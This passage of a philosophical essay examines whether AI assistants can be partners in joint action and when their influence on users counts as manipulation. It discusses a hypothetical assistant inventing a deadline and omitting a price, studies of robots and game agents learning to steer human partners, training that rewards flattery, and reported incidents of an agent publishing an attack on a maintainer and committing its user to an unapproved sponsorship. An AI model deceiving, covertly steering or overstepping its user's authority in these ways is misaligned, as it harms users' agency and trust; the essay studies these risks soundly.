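A colleague who invents a deadline has a reason for doing so, and the person he misled can demand to know it. An AI assistant might produce the same false deadline without having any reasons or intentions. Without intentions, it would not qualify as a partner under most theories of joint action, or as a manipulator under most definitions of manipulation.

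### What present agents do

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps, usually with a language model choosing them. In an example from *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025; working paper, updated July 2026), a person asks an agent for a cinema ticket. Without further prompting, the agent looks up showings and reviews, considers which films the person has liked before, and buys a ticket. Chai and Railton say that most modern agents already have components for planning, memory and continual adaptation, but that people still set most of the agents' goals.

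An AI agent that can plan does much of what a partner does. It fills in subplans, adjusts them when the user changes something, and keeps working for a long time. Bratman holds that the capacity for planning, with certain further elements, is enough for people to act together, so such an agent would already have much of what it needs to act jointly with a person. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes "language agents", which place a language model inside a larger system for long-term planning, as full planning agents.

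In *Acting with AI*, a paper on legal liability, Yao (2026) denies that current systems form intentions about what "we" will do, and says they create a "functional illusion" of shared activity. "Illusion" seems too strong for some of this activity. If a person moves a paragraph and the assistant rewrites the next one to fit, it really has responded to her. She would be mistaken only if she also assumed that it was committed to the report, or to her.

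Others doubt that these systems have any intentions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) grants only that their capacities support "as-if" descriptions in terms of goals and memory. It also reports Montemayor's argument that GPT-3, an early language model, had no communicative intentions because it had no communicative goals and couldn't take part in jointly purposeful interaction. GPT-3 only continued a text, so this argument does not automatically apply to agents that ask what a user wants and act on the answer.

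### Whether a partner must answer for its reasons

In *Conceptualizing Agency*, a 2025 workshop paper, Zhang and Varshney deny that work with an AI is joint action. They start from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's view that people who act intentionally know what they are doing, and why, without needing to observe themselves. A man who sketches a robot can say why he shaded its arm, but if an AI tool did the shading, he may only be able to say that it came out that way.

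Human collaborators also do things they can't explain. An actor may not know why a scene matters to the play, but she can rely on the playwright, who does know. Zhang and Varshney take this idea, "epistemic deferment", from the philosopher Ben Laurence. It lets sailors in a storm act intentionally as a crew even if only the captain knows the whole plan. In their view, if the playwright replaces the actor with a system that reads the lines aloud, the playwright and the system don't share an intention, because joint action requires each party to be conscious of the other's consciousness of what they are doing. They add that even a perfect model of human minds wouldn't meet this requirement.

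Current AI agents meet part of this requirement. If the person asks why the draft favours supplier B, the assistant can give reasons and revise the text in response to an objection. Zhang and Varshney's remark that AI-assisted tasks "remain static" no longer applies to such systems. The agents probably fail the rest of the requirement because, as Chai and Railton say, there is currently little reason to think that AI agents have conscious experience.

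But it is unclear why consciousness should be necessary. Zhang and Varshney call the machine's explanations simulated, without showing what consciousness would add to the exchange. Their case would be stronger if they appealed to accountability. A colleague who explains why he left out the price is vouching for his explanation, and if it proves false he may lose her trust or his job. An assistant's explanation may not reflect what produced the draft, and the assistant loses nothing if it is false. This is a good reason to rely on the assistant less, and it makes the assistant a poor partner in one important respect, but it may not rule out the two writing a report together.

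### Between a tool and a colleague

In *The AI-Stance* (2023), Strasser and Wilby place some interactions with machines between using a tool and acting with another person. They reject two common arguments for calling every machine a tool. The philosopher Donald Davidson held that nothing can act intentionally without a large, coherent network of beliefs and desires. Strasser and Wilby reply that infants and some animals seem to take part in joint actions without such a network, and that children acquire one gradually. John Searle held that mental states are biological, like digestion. Strasser and Wilby reply that biology may be only one way to produce agency.

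They propose an asymmetric kind of joint action, in which the machine is fully rational about means but can't choose or reconsider ends. They quote Daniel Dennett's claim that if Watson, the IBM system that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, ever entered fully into the practice of giving and evaluating reasons, it would stop being merely a tool and "become a colleague".

Present agents clearly meet the requirement about means. Strasser and Wilby say that machines are "completely silent" about ends, but this is no longer quite right. An assistant that recommends a supplier has to weigh speed against price, and it can discuss that choice if the person raises it. This doesn't mean that the assistant has ends of its own. Chai and Railton's observation that people still set most goals supports the broader contrast.

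Strasser (2024), in *What are we doing when we interact with LLMs?*, adds that partners need some ability to anticipate each other and some sense of commitment. In the most minimal case, only the human has the sense of commitment. Strasser and Schwitzgebel, in *Quasi-Sociality*, likewise treat these interactions as neither mere tool use nor properly social. This intermediate category seems to describe present agents best. But the arrangement could go wrong, because a person who feels committed may be reluctant to doubt her partner or to start again with another, while nothing similar restrains the assistant.

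### A collective agent without shared consciousness

*Cognitive Integration for Hybrid Collective Agency* (2025) goes further and argues that a person and a machine can form a collective agent. The paper gives three criteria:

- *Goal alignment*: the parts of the system pursue a unified set of goals, and the machine's objectives fit human values.
- *Functional complementarity*: each part contributes something that the other lacks. A doctor understands a patient's circumstances, for example, while an AI finds patterns in thousands of scans.
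- *Stable interactivity*: the parts keep working together reliably and recover from errors.

None of these requires the machine to be conscious. The paper considers the objection that they are too broad, since a notebook also contributes to what its owner does. It answers this by distinguishing contributions that help constitute the collective's thinking from merely instrumental ones.

An agent that adapts over a long task can plausibly satisfy the second and third criteria. The first is harder to satisfy. If the company operating the assistant has told it to favour B, the assistant and the person don't have the same goals, even if they work together smoothly.

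Even where all three hold, we learn little about how the members treat each other. A hiring committee may be a collective agent even if one member manipulates the rest. So a person and her AI assistant could form a collective agent, and she could still have reason to object to how the assistant influenced her.

### Joint action without rich shared intentions

The remaining approach is to ask less of human partners as well. Asarnow, in *Shared Agency without Shared Intention*, imagines a series of creatures that can't make long-term plans. The most sophisticated of the early ones has beliefs and desires about other creatures' minds. Two of them walk down Fifth Avenue, and each most desires that:

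- both of them walk, by way of their own desires to walk;
- each continues if and only if the other does;
- each responds to what the other does and wants;
- neither does anything incompatible with what the other most desires.

Each creature also has true beliefs about all of this. Asarnow argues that if these desires are stable and the creatures act on them, they share agency as much as two acquaintances who meet on 65th Street and chat until one turns off at 59th, though the creatures can't plan a party together.

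This argument applies better to small children and animals than to AI systems. Asarnow describes creatures that have desires but no plans, whereas an AI agent obviously plans, but it is doubtful whether it desires anything. If we say that it "desires" whatever it reliably works towards, it might meet the first three conditions when it does a task as the user wants, asks when the request is unclear, and stops when she stops. It would violate the last condition, which is meant to rule out some manipulation and deception, if it invented a deadline. But Asarnow claims only that these conditions are sufficient for joint action, so an agent that fails them might still act jointly in some other way.

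Story (2020), in *Essays Concerning the Social Dimensions of Human Agency*, lowers the requirements for joint action in a different way. A colleague phones and asks you to find a document in your shared office. She sends you to the filing cabinet, then the bookshelf, then her desk. Story says you search for the document jointly, although only she deliberates and you adopt her intentions. Young children can join in with adults in the same way, before they understand much about other minds.

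An assistant that carries out an instruction does something similar to a three-year-old following directions, but what is enough for joint action in the child may not be enough in a machine. The child can form intentions before anyone directs her, and adopting someone else's intention requires that ability. Story also says that a person who follows directions functions as an extension of the director's agency. This describes many assistants well, but it makes them sound less like partners.

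Salomone-Sehr's definition would be the easiest for an AI assistant to satisfy, because it requires only a common plan that helps explain why everyone conforms to it. If the assistant's outputs count as actions, a person and an assistant act together when both work from the person's outline. It is much more doubtful that they also share an intention.

### Manipulation without an intention

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden and intentional, and Noggle's and Renzo's accounts also require an intention. If AI systems have no intentions, these accounts imply that an assistant doesn't manipulate anyone by inventing a deadline, even when its message matches a manipulative colleague's word for word. Cardiff University's *Unravelling the Complexity of Manipulation Theories* makes this objection to intention-based theories in general. When AI produces or selects a message,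 the intention behind it is often missing or hard to identify, yet the message may still seem manipulative.

One response is to define intention so that a machine can have it. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, say that a system intends a behaviour if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective. They stress that they are making no claim about whether the system has a mind or moral status. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) uses the same definition to separate purposeful from incidental manipulation.

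Carroll and colleagues also describe a more detailed test of intention by Henry Ashton. For the false deadline, it requires that the assistant could have written something else, could observe whether the person chose B, foresaw that the deadline would lead her to choose it, and would benefit if she did. The last two are difficult to establish because a language model's picture of the world is implicit in its internal workings. A test based on work by Zachary Kenton and colleagues relies more on behaviour. If a system changes its behaviour in ways that maintain its influence over someone, planning is a likely explanation. If the person said that deadlines never hurry her, and the assistant then started telling her that her boss prefers B, this would be much better evidence of an intention than the deadline alone.

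Other accounts require less than an intention to manipulate. Marcia Baron requires only that the manipulator intends to achieve some aim and is reckless about how. Klenk's account seems better suited to machines, since it requires only that the influencer doesn't care whether the method reveals reasons to the person being influenced. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk now calls this "indifference" instead of "carelessness", which suggested that manipulators are lazy, when many of them plan thoroughly.

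We can judge whether an AI system is indifferent to reasons by asking what explains its output, even if it can't care about anything. If it invents deadlines because users in training responded well to urgent messages, the explanation has nothing to do with giving people reasons. The same may be true of its good arguments, if it produces them only because users approved of them. Klenk's account would then count almost all of the system's persuasive writing as manipulation. Someone who accepts this result should want developers to reward sound reasons directly, rather than whatever users like.

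Manipulation can also be defined by its effects, regardless of the influencer's state of mind. According to Carroll and colleagues, Kenton and colleagues avoid the question of intent and ask, among other things, whether a system has bypassed a person's deliberation or given her faulty beliefs. They acknowledge that their definition may include a harmless story that plays on the emotions. It could also wrongly include accidents, such as a clock that runs fast and makes someone rush a decision.

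The assistant differs from the clock if its influence is non-accidental, meaning that it produces the false deadline because such messages tend to influence people. Any account should, it seems, require at least this. An account that requires nothing more is useful for deciding which systems to correct, since the person is misled whether or not anyone intended it. Tarsney argues in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* that AI-generated content should meet stricter standards on deception and manipulation than we ordinarily apply to people, and not requiring intention is one way to set such a standard. Blame also requires someone who intended the influence or should have prevented it.

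### The people behind the system

Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024) considers whether people who accuse algorithms of manipulation are speaking loosely, and the real manipulators are the designers or their companies. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) says we can attribute intention to an AI based on what its designers intended, what the product is for, what the user intended, or what effects were foreseeable. Foreseeability is closer to a test for negligence than for intention.

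In the report case, the answer depends on why the assistant invented the deadline:

- The operating company told it to create urgency in favour of B. The company manipulates the person by means of the assistant, much as Iago uses planted evidence.
- The developer trained it on users' approval and it learned that urgency works. Nobody wanted the lie. If the developer could have foreseen it and didn't check, the developer was reckless or negligent, and on Baron's or Klenk's account may be a manipulator.
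- The person asked it to hurry her along. Then she has some responsibility for the pressure, though not for a lie about B's offer that she didn't ask for.
- Nobody could reasonably have foreseen it. She has still acted on a false belief, but there may be no human manipulator to blame.

Yao discusses a case that falls between the second and the last. In February 2026 a software maintainer reported that an autonomous coding agent had published a personal attack on him after he rejected its contribution. The agent's operator had reportedly given it wide freedom to find bugs, respond to comments and blog, and hadn't reviewed the post. The operator apparently didn't intend to pressure the maintainer, but deployed a system that could. Yao says the key question is whether a person or institution designed, deployed or ran a system that could publish false claims without meaningful review.

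A system may still be a manipulator even if a human is responsible for what it does, since people also manipulate others on someone else's orders. Calling the system a manipulator doesn't excuse anyone, however. Carroll and colleagues, who are willing to speak of a system's intent, insist that designers remain responsible for its safety.

### What changes if the assistant is a partner

Salomone-Sehr's Agency Condition applies only to participants in an activity. If an AI assistant isn't a participant, giving a person a false deadline can't turn their cooperation into something else, because they were never cooperating. She can't complain that the assistant betrayed a partnership, but she still hurries her decision because of a deadline that doesn't exist, and this harms her agency just as a colleague's lie would.

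She may be able to make that complaint about the company. Yao observes that users who treat these systems as competent partners delegate trust to them and oversee them less. A company that sells an assistant as a collaborator encourages this, so it can't easily defend a one-sided draft by saying that software has no duty to be candid. She stopped looking up prices because the company led her to expect that the assistant would report them.

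If the assistant is a partner, she can also object to the lie as a breach of their cooperation. The Agency Condition would also imply that a user who tricks the assistant into doing something isn't cooperating with it, if the assistant has agency of the relevant kind.

### When the assistant steers its user

Bratman's theory is about small groups of equals. In *Designing Human-Agent Collaborations*, Cila (2022) uses it to draw up questions for designers of AI partners, such as how the person and the AI should divide tasks and offer help. She notes that the theory leaves out activities with a structure of authority, such as an orchestra following its conductor. Work with an AI assistant usually has such a structure, because the user gives instructions and can reject the result. Zhang and Varshney cite research by Tschopp and colleagues that suggests people's relationships with AI are often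 mainly hierarchical.

A person can steer someone who has authority over them. A minister decides policy, but she can't read everything herself, so she depends on a civil servant's briefing, and what he writes influences what she decides. He can do this without authority, which is a right to decide, because steering requires only some control over what the decider knows or which options she has left.

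Yao distinguishes tasks in which the user sets the "what" and the agent the "how" from tasks in which the agent recommends an action and the user carries it out. The *New York Times* reported an example of the first kind in March 2026. A man asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it negotiated with a Swiss businessman and agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. He said he couldn't pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. The agent hadn't persuaded him of anything or played on any weakness, so this doesn't look like manipulation. But it worsened his options by making a commitment for him that he had never considered.

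The report case begins in the same way, with the person setting the task and the assistant choosing how to write the draft. But the draft contains a recommendation, so in choosing how to write it, the assistant also influences what it recommends. If she then accepts its suggestions one after another without much thought, she is like the person in Story's example who searches the office on a colleague's directions. But a human colleague has intentions she can adopt, while the plan behind the assistant's suggestions may belong to the operating company or to no one.

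Yao proposes that agents describe any high-risk action and get the user's confirmation before taking it. This would probably have prevented the Davos sponsorship. It would help less with a draft that omits supplier A's price, because the person would be relying on that draft when she confirmed. She is entitled to ask the assistant for a full price comparison, but she won't think to ask unless she suspects that something is missing.

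## Models of machines that influence the person they work with

An assistant can learn to steer its user even if nobody told it to. Developers train many such systems by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and gradually favours the actions that earn more. When the system shares a task with a person, its reward depends partly on what the person does, and the person responds to the system. The system can therefore raise its reward by influencing the person, as well as by changing the draft or table they are working on.

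Roboticists write the team's reward at each step as R(x, a_R, a_H), where x is the state of the task, a_R is the robot's action and a_H is the human's. Training searches for a policy, a rule for choosing a_R, that maximises the expected total reward. Any robot action that makes a useful human action more likely counts in the robot's favour, whether it works by informing the person, tempting her or standing in her way.

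### A robot that guides its partner

*Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa, 2017) describes a person and a robot called HERB carrying a table out of a room. They can turn the table so that HERB faces the door or faces away from it. Facing the door is better because HERB's forward-facing sensor can then see the exit, but a new partner doesn't know this and may start turning the table the other way.

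The robot's policy relies on an estimate of α, the probability that a person who disagrees with the robot will switch to its way of doing the task at the next step. The robot starts by treating five values from 0 to 1 as equally likely and revises those odds as they work. Ignoring a small allowance for random moves, one refusal lowers the average estimate from 0.5 to 0.25, and a second lowers it to about 0.17. The robot keeps turning the table its own way until the person seems unlikely to follow, then switches to the person's way because otherwise they would never finish.

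The researchers tested this online with 69 people, who clicked buttons to turn the table and watched videos of the result. They made the worse direction look closer by starting the table at a slight tilt, and excluded anyone who already preferred the robot's direction. Of the people who worked with the guiding robot, 57% ended up turning the table its way, compared with 26% of those who worked with a robot that had learned their preference by swapping roles with them. A third robot never gave way, so everyone had to follow it. People rated the guiding robot as more trustworthy than the third robot, but they weren't significantly more satisfied with it.

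The guiding robot gives no reasons. It steers by temporarily blocking the person's plan, since the table doesn't move if they turn it in opposite directions. This would be close to coercion if the person had no alternative, but she can get her way by persisting. In a related experiment, in which 58 people had to pass the robot in a hallway, one participant explained, "I knew that the robot would change if I stood my ground." That encounter was more like bargaining, with the participant also steering the robot.

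In a follow-up study, *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues (2017) let the robot speak. Among 151 participants, 60% adapted to a silent robot, 79% to one that could say "I think I know the best way of doing the task", and 100% to one that could say "Let's rotate the table clockwise". The first two rates did not differ significantly. People trusted the robot that gave commands about as much as the silent one, but the researchers couldn't show the same for the robot that said it knew best. One participant wondered whether it knew a better way or "was programmed to oppose me". When the robot dropped "I think", 90% adapted, again not a significant difference, and people still doubted it.

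The second kind of statement, which Nikolaidis and colleagues describe as telling the partner *why* the robot acts as it does, doesn't give a reason that anyone could examine. "My sensor needs to see the door" would have been rational persuasion, but the researchers didn't test anything like it. Their results suggest that people readily follow an open request and are more suspicious of a claim to superior knowledge that they can't check.

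The model of the talking robot represents the robot's claim to know best as an action that may raise α, and selects it when the person seems unwilling to adapt. The claim happened to be true, but a false claim that raised α by the same amount would have scored just as well, because the calculation doesn't take truth into account. Klenk considers this indifference to reasons the mark of manipulation.

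### Learning to influence a partner in Overcooked

The table-carrying robot used a model of people that its designers had written. Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023), in *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a system can instead learn strategies for influencing people from recordings in which nobody uses those strategies successfully. The learning is "offline" because the system uses the recordings rather than practising on people. The researchers used a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two players share a kitchen, put ingredients in pots, and plate and deliver soup.

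For the first experiment, they recorded 20 games of 1,200 steps under the standard rules, and five more in which one player earned a small reward for moving ingredients to counters without the other player knowing. Then they changed what counted as success. In one new task, a soup earned double if the human partner delivered it. The trained agent learned to put a plate on the counter next to the person. In one game, the person dropped an onion, picked up the plate and served the soup.

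No recorded player had done this on purpose, but the recordings contained both steps. Sometimes a player put down a plate they had picked up by mistake on a counter, and sometimes a player picked up a plate that happened to be nearby. The learning method estimates how much reward is likely to follow from each situation. A plate near the partner often led to a served soup, so the method assigned a high value to that situation and to the moves that brought it about.

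In the second experiment, tomato soups earned double, and the agent also learned to estimate its partner's current strategy from their recent moves. If the partner seemed to be heading for the onions, the agent blocked the way. Once the partner turned to the tomatoes, the agent went back to its own work. The researchers hoped the partner would keep choosing tomatoes after the blocking stopped.

Ten people tested the agents, playing 30 games of 400 steps for each method and kitchen layout. The influencing agents scored higher than agents that only imitated the recordings. They also earned much more in the last 100 steps of a game than in the first 100, but this is weak evidence of influence, because the first soup takes time to cook and people improve with practice. More convincing evidence comes from a test that paired the agents from the second experiment with a program that always fetched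 onions. All the methods did about equally well with this partner, so the influencing agent's advantage seems to come from changing what the person does.

Placing a plate within reach makes one option easier and leaves the others open, while blocking the onions takes an option away. The agent might have avoided blocking them by saying that tomatoes were worth double, but it could only stand still, move in four directions, or pick up and put down objects. No amount of training could therefore have produced rational persuasion. Hong and colleagues call influence a "double-edged sword" because an agent that pursues the wrong objective will make its partner worse at what the partner wants.

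Later systems have more ways to respond to a partner. In *Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation*, a 2025 study of household tasks, a robot estimates how likely a person is to help and divides up the work accordingly. In one session, the estimate fell to 5% after the person refused two requests. The robot then explained that it couldn't use scissors, the person agreed to the next two requests, and the estimate rose to 80%. The robot gave the person a real reason, though this is only one session. By contrast, *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) describes robots that move in ways that lead people to reveal what they want through their behaviour. A robot could use this to help someone without asking tiresome questions, or to beat them in a competition.

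High team scores don't show who has adapted to whom. *Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (2026) reports that an agent designed to adapt to its partner earned 22% to 47% more joint reward with real people than a competing system. That is good evidence of better coordination, but joint reward could also rise if a person gave up her own plan. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics, sensibly recommends that evaluations identify which gains come from changes in human behaviour.

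### When the person's values change

In Overcooked, the influence changes what the partner does but not what counts as a good soup. An assistant that talks to someone for months may also change what she wants. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend the standard model of reinforcement learning to cover this. Their model consists of ⟨S, Θ, 𝒜, T, R_θ⟩:

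- S is the set of states the world can be in, and 𝒜 is the set of actions the system can take.
- Θ is the set of "cognitive states" the person can be in. Each one, written θ, includes whatever affects how she judges things, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that the world moves to state s′ and the person to state θ′, if they start from s and θ and the system takes action a.
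- R_θ(s, a, s′) is how good that step is in the eyes of someone in cognitive state θ.

The standard model has only one reward function. Here the same step can have several scores, and the designer has to choose which one the system should maximise.

Suppose Bob doesn't want a recommender system to show him conspiracy theories, but if it did, he would become a believer and want more. He scores the first exposure at −100 and each later one at 100. After three exposures the total is 100, which beats leaving him alone, so a system that adds up his scores as they come in will convert him. The numbers could be the same if Bob instead dreaded swimming lessons but loved them once he could swim, and most people would be glad that somebody pushed him. Refusing to count the scores he gives after he changes would therefore rule out the swimming lessons as well as the conspiracy theories. Carroll and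 colleagues conclude that we may not be able to tell from the formal structure alone which influence is acceptable.

They define influence neutrally, as any change in how a person's values develop compared with what would have happened if the system had done nothing. They then compare eight objectives that a designer might choose:

| Objective | Which values judge each step | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
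| Real-time reward | Those the person has at that step | Rewards changing her if this pays off later |
| Final reward | Those she has at the end | Ignores everything she wanted earlier |
| Initial reward | Those she had at the start | Can lock in old values or push her into a life she will dislike |
| Natural shifts | Those she would have had without the system | Can still steer her, and gives up on helping her improve on them |
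| Constrained real-time reward | Her current values, but the system may not alter how they develop | Often allows nothing except inaction |
| Myopic reward | Her current values, looking one step ahead | Makes the system less capable and still permits clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designer considers correct | Someone has to choose it, and it can still lead her away from those values |
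| Unambiguous improvement ("ParetoUD") | All the values she could come to have, each of which must rate the result at least as high as inaction | Often allows nothing except inaction |

The problem with initial reward is the least obvious, because a system that judges everything by the person's initial values might seem to have no reason to change them. Carroll and colleagues illustrate the problem with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A system that serves his initial values encourages him to become a poet and keeps him at it, however miserable he is.

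Shortening the period over which the system adds up rewards doesn't reliably help either. A system that looks only one step ahead can't plan to change someone over many steps, but it will choose clickbait because it ignores the later loss of trust. Lengthening the period makes the system account for that loss, but also lets it pursue changes to the person that take longer to produce reward.

In practice, developers commonly train chatbots on the judgments of people who have read their answers. Carroll and colleagues compare this to the final-reward objective, because the judgment comes after the answer has had its effect. Without special precautions, such training can reward a chatbot for winning the judges over by flattering them, sounding authoritative or leaving things out. The comparison simplifies a good deal, since the judges aren't usually the eventual users, but it explains why a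 chatbot might learn to flatter without being instructed to.

None of the eight objectives avoids both unwanted influence and excessive caution, but this does not prove that no better objective exists. The finding also concerns the *best* policy under each objective. Carroll and colleagues point out that people help one another acceptably without any theory of what is best for someone whose values change.

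### The report case in numbers

Suppose the person choosing a supplier values A at 6 and B at 5, so she recommends A if the assistant does nothing. Instead, the assistant gives her the one-sided draft, which leaves out the price difference. She now values B at 9 and A still at 6, so she recommends B.

| | She recommends A | The draft leads her to B |
|---|---|---|
| Judged by her first values | 6 | 5 |
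| Judged by her later values | 6 | 9 |

Steering her was a success by her later values, scoring 9 against 6 for not steering her, but a mistake by her first values, scoring 5 against 6. She held her first values before the assistant interfered, but that may not make them the right ones to judge by.

Now suppose instead that the assistant leaves nothing out and truthfully tells her that B includes five years of free repairs, which she didn't know and which matter to her employer. She again values B at 9, and every number in the table stays the same. An assistant that serves her first values has a reason not to mention the repairs, and one that serves her later values would score equally well with the one-sided draft. The unambiguous-improvement objective rules out both the truthful message and the one-sided draft, because her first values rate B below A. None of these scores can distinguish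 the two, because they measure only the outcome and not how the assistant changed her mind.

One reply is that the assistant should serve the values she would have if she knew all the relevant facts. Suppose she would value A at 8 and B at 7 if she knew that A's price was lower. The one-sided draft then leaves her one point worse off. In the case of the repairs, her informed values are 6 for A and 9 for B, so telling her about them leaves her three points better off. This standard gives the right answer in both cases. But it is a version of privileged reward, as listed in the table, so somebody still has to work out what she would think if fully informed, and an assistant that favours B is not the best judge of that.

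A second reply is that the example confuses values with beliefs. The person may have always wanted a cheap, reliable supplier and only learned, or failed to learn, which one that was. If so, we can keep her goal fixed and score her choice by the facts. The draft then fails because A is actually cheaper, and the news about repairs succeeds because the repairs are actually free. This seems right for most of what an assistant does at work. It stops helping if months of such drafts lead her to care more about speed and less about price, because we then have no fixed goal to score her choices against.

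### Four marks of AI manipulation

Another approach is to look at the influence itself. Carroll, Chan and colleagues, in their 2023 paper on manipulation by AI systems, identify four marks on which definitions of such manipulation depend:

- *Incentive*: influencing people in this way would increase the system's reward in training.
- *Intent*: the system behaves as if it were planning to have this influence.
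- *Covertness*: the person isn't aware of how the system is trying to change her.
- *Harm*: the influence leaves her worse off.

Under their definition, which uses the first three, a system manipulates someone if it acts as though it were pursuing an incentive to change her, intentionally and covertly.

Covertness distinguishes the two versions of the report case, which the scores couldn't do. The assistant may have the same incentive in both, if it is rewarded for her approval, and it may plan equally carefully in both. But she can see the free repairs and ask about them, whereas she can't see the missing price. Covertness is harder to judge when someone can see the influence but not its purpose. The Overcooked partner sees the plate on the counter but may not realise that it is there to make them serve the soup.

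It was sensible to leave harm out of the definition. To say that the draft harmed her, we have to decide whether to judge by the 5 or by the 9, which is again the problem of which values count. Without a harm condition, the definition may include a covert reminder that everyone would welcome. This is tolerable for an engineer, because people can still use a definition that flags too much to decide which systems to examine.

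### Fulfilling intentions while depleting options

Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* that we should expect very capable systems to leave their users with less control over their lives, even if the systems are truthful and do only what their users intend. This is because people's intentions can be influenced. A system that optimizes for people's approval can satisfy someone with few, predictable goals more easily than someone with many difficult ones, so it will tend to simplify what people want.

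They define agency as the future availability of options that lead to well-being. If g₁ to g_n are the goals open to a person at time t, her agency is the sum F_t = f(g₁) + … + f(g_n), where f measures how much each goal contributes to her well-being and how able she is to achieve it. To prevent a large gain on one goal from offsetting the loss of another, they multiply the value of any goal whose value has fallen by a penalty factor ζ. Suppose two goals are worth 6 and 5, and a recommendation changes them to 3 and 9. The plain sum rises from 11 to 12. With ζ set at one half, the new total is 1.5 + 9 = 10.5, so the recommendation counts as a loss of agency.

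Their simulation gives a person four options that pay equally well in the long run. When only random events push her valuations up and down, she keeps choosing all four. Then the simulation adds an assistant that recommends whichever option looks best to her, and each recommendation slightly raises her valuation of that option. This nudge is 1/200 the size of the random pushes, yet by the end of 10,000 steps she chooses one option almost exclusively. An assistant that knows only her original values reduces the effect but doesn't remove it.

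This result is not so surprising, because random pushes mostly cancel out while nudges in one direction add up. Ten thousand random pushes of size 1 typically leave a net shift of about 100, while ten thousand nudges of 1/200 in the same direction produce a shift of 50. The nudge also reinforces itself, since each recommendation makes the same option look better next time. The simulation leaves out anything that might counteract this, such as boredom, a friend's advice or the person noticing that she always does the same thing.

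She has probably not lost any agency either, if agency means the ability to form intentions for reasons and act on them. The other three options are still available, but she no longer wants them. A person who finds a good supplier and stays with it narrows her choices in the same way, and may simply have learned something. The simulation is troubling because her favourite is no better than the other options, so her preference reflects the assistant's habit rather than any difference between them.

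Mitelut and colleagues propose that AI systems should calculate how their actions affect people's agency and avoid depleting it. In their simulation, a fixed limit on how far the assistant may shift a value largely preserves her choices. This limit is crude but useful, because the assistant doesn't need to know which values are good. The full proposal does require the assistant to know what is good for her if f measures how good an option really is. If f measures only how good she thinks the option is, a truthful warning that supplier A is about to go bankrupt counts as a loss of agency.

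### Byrnes on defining manipulation

Rules that prevent tricks repeatedly turn out to prevent good advice too. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes suspects that this is because "manipulation" has no clean definition. People's goals are partly unsettled and open to influence, so we can't define manipulation as whatever moves them away from what they want.

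He thinks that our ordinary concept of manipulation depends on a mistaken picture of free will, in which a person's desires have no earlier causes. If Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, we trace the act back to Bob's will and say that Bob manipulated him. But all desires have earlier causes, including the ones we call our own. The better a machine can predict how people respond to its actions, the less use it will have for distinguishing outside influences from a person's own choices. People who are good at influencing others also tend to describe what they do as counsel or inspiration, and a machine might do the same.

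Byrnes finds that none of the alternatives meets his needs. A system that avoids changing people's values would have to withhold many truths from them. One that is indifferent to what people end up believing would be a poor teacher, because explaining something difficult requires trying to get the other person to understand it. One that relies on people's judgments of which conversations were manipulative may gradually shift those judgments too.

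Several readers object in the comments. One defines deception without mentioning free will. Under this definition, a system deceives a person when it states falsehoods or partial truths that predictably give her false beliefs, and she acts on those beliefs in a way that furthers the system's preferences. This covers both the invented deadline and the missing price. Another points out that there are clear cases and that people can consent to influence, as they do in therapy. A third replies that some people who consent to coaching later feel that their coach manipulated them, so consent is only a prediction about whether they will be glad of the result.

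A more ambitious reply is that a good definition must exist because intelligent systems need one. A capable mind divides a problem into smaller ones, and it would fail if the part working on one could take over the parts working on the others. Whatever prevents this might serve as a natural standard of non-manipulation. But nobody in the discussion can say what it is, and people do sometimes get so absorbed in a subtask that they forget its purpose.

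The free-will diagnosis is the weaker part of Byrnes's argument. Philosophers such as Renzo define manipulation by whether someone interferes with a person's response to her reasons, and that response can itself have causes. The free repairs caused the person to change her mind about B, but she wouldn't have changed it if the repairs had cost money. The one-sided draft, by contrast, would have influenced her just as much if A had been half the price. This difference doesn't depend on uncaused choices, and we could test for it.

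Byrnes's worry about optimisation is harder to answer. Jongepier and Klenk are right that geologists can study mountains without an exact boundary, but mountains don't change in response to how they are classified. A system that earns rewards for influencing people, and penalties for whatever its designers have listed as manipulation, will tend to find ways to influence them that aren't on the list. A longer list helps, and so does asking the system to report borderline cases, but a capable enough system might also influence which cases seem borderline.

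This worry is much stronger for the future systems Byrnes has in mind, which would pursue their own goals over long periods, than for an assistant that drafts a recommendation. He declines to comment on language models. A developer can weaken the assistant's incentive to manipulate, without defining manipulation, by rewarding it when the user understands the comparison correctly rather than when she picks a particular supplier or says she is pleased. Byrnes would reply that beliefs and desires are entangled, so a system that shapes one also shapes the other. That is true, but an assistant that gets no extra reward when she chooses B has much less incentive to hide the price of A.

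## Experiments on feeling in control and on what people count as acting together

The person in the report case might expect to notice if the assistant were steering her, because her choice would no longer feel like her own. Psychologists use the term "sense of agency" for the feeling that one is causing an action and its effects. They distinguish the background feeling people have while acting, which they rarely notice, from the judgement they make afterwards if asked whether they caused an outcome. Both the feeling and the judgement can be wrong about who was in control.

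### A cursor with two drivers

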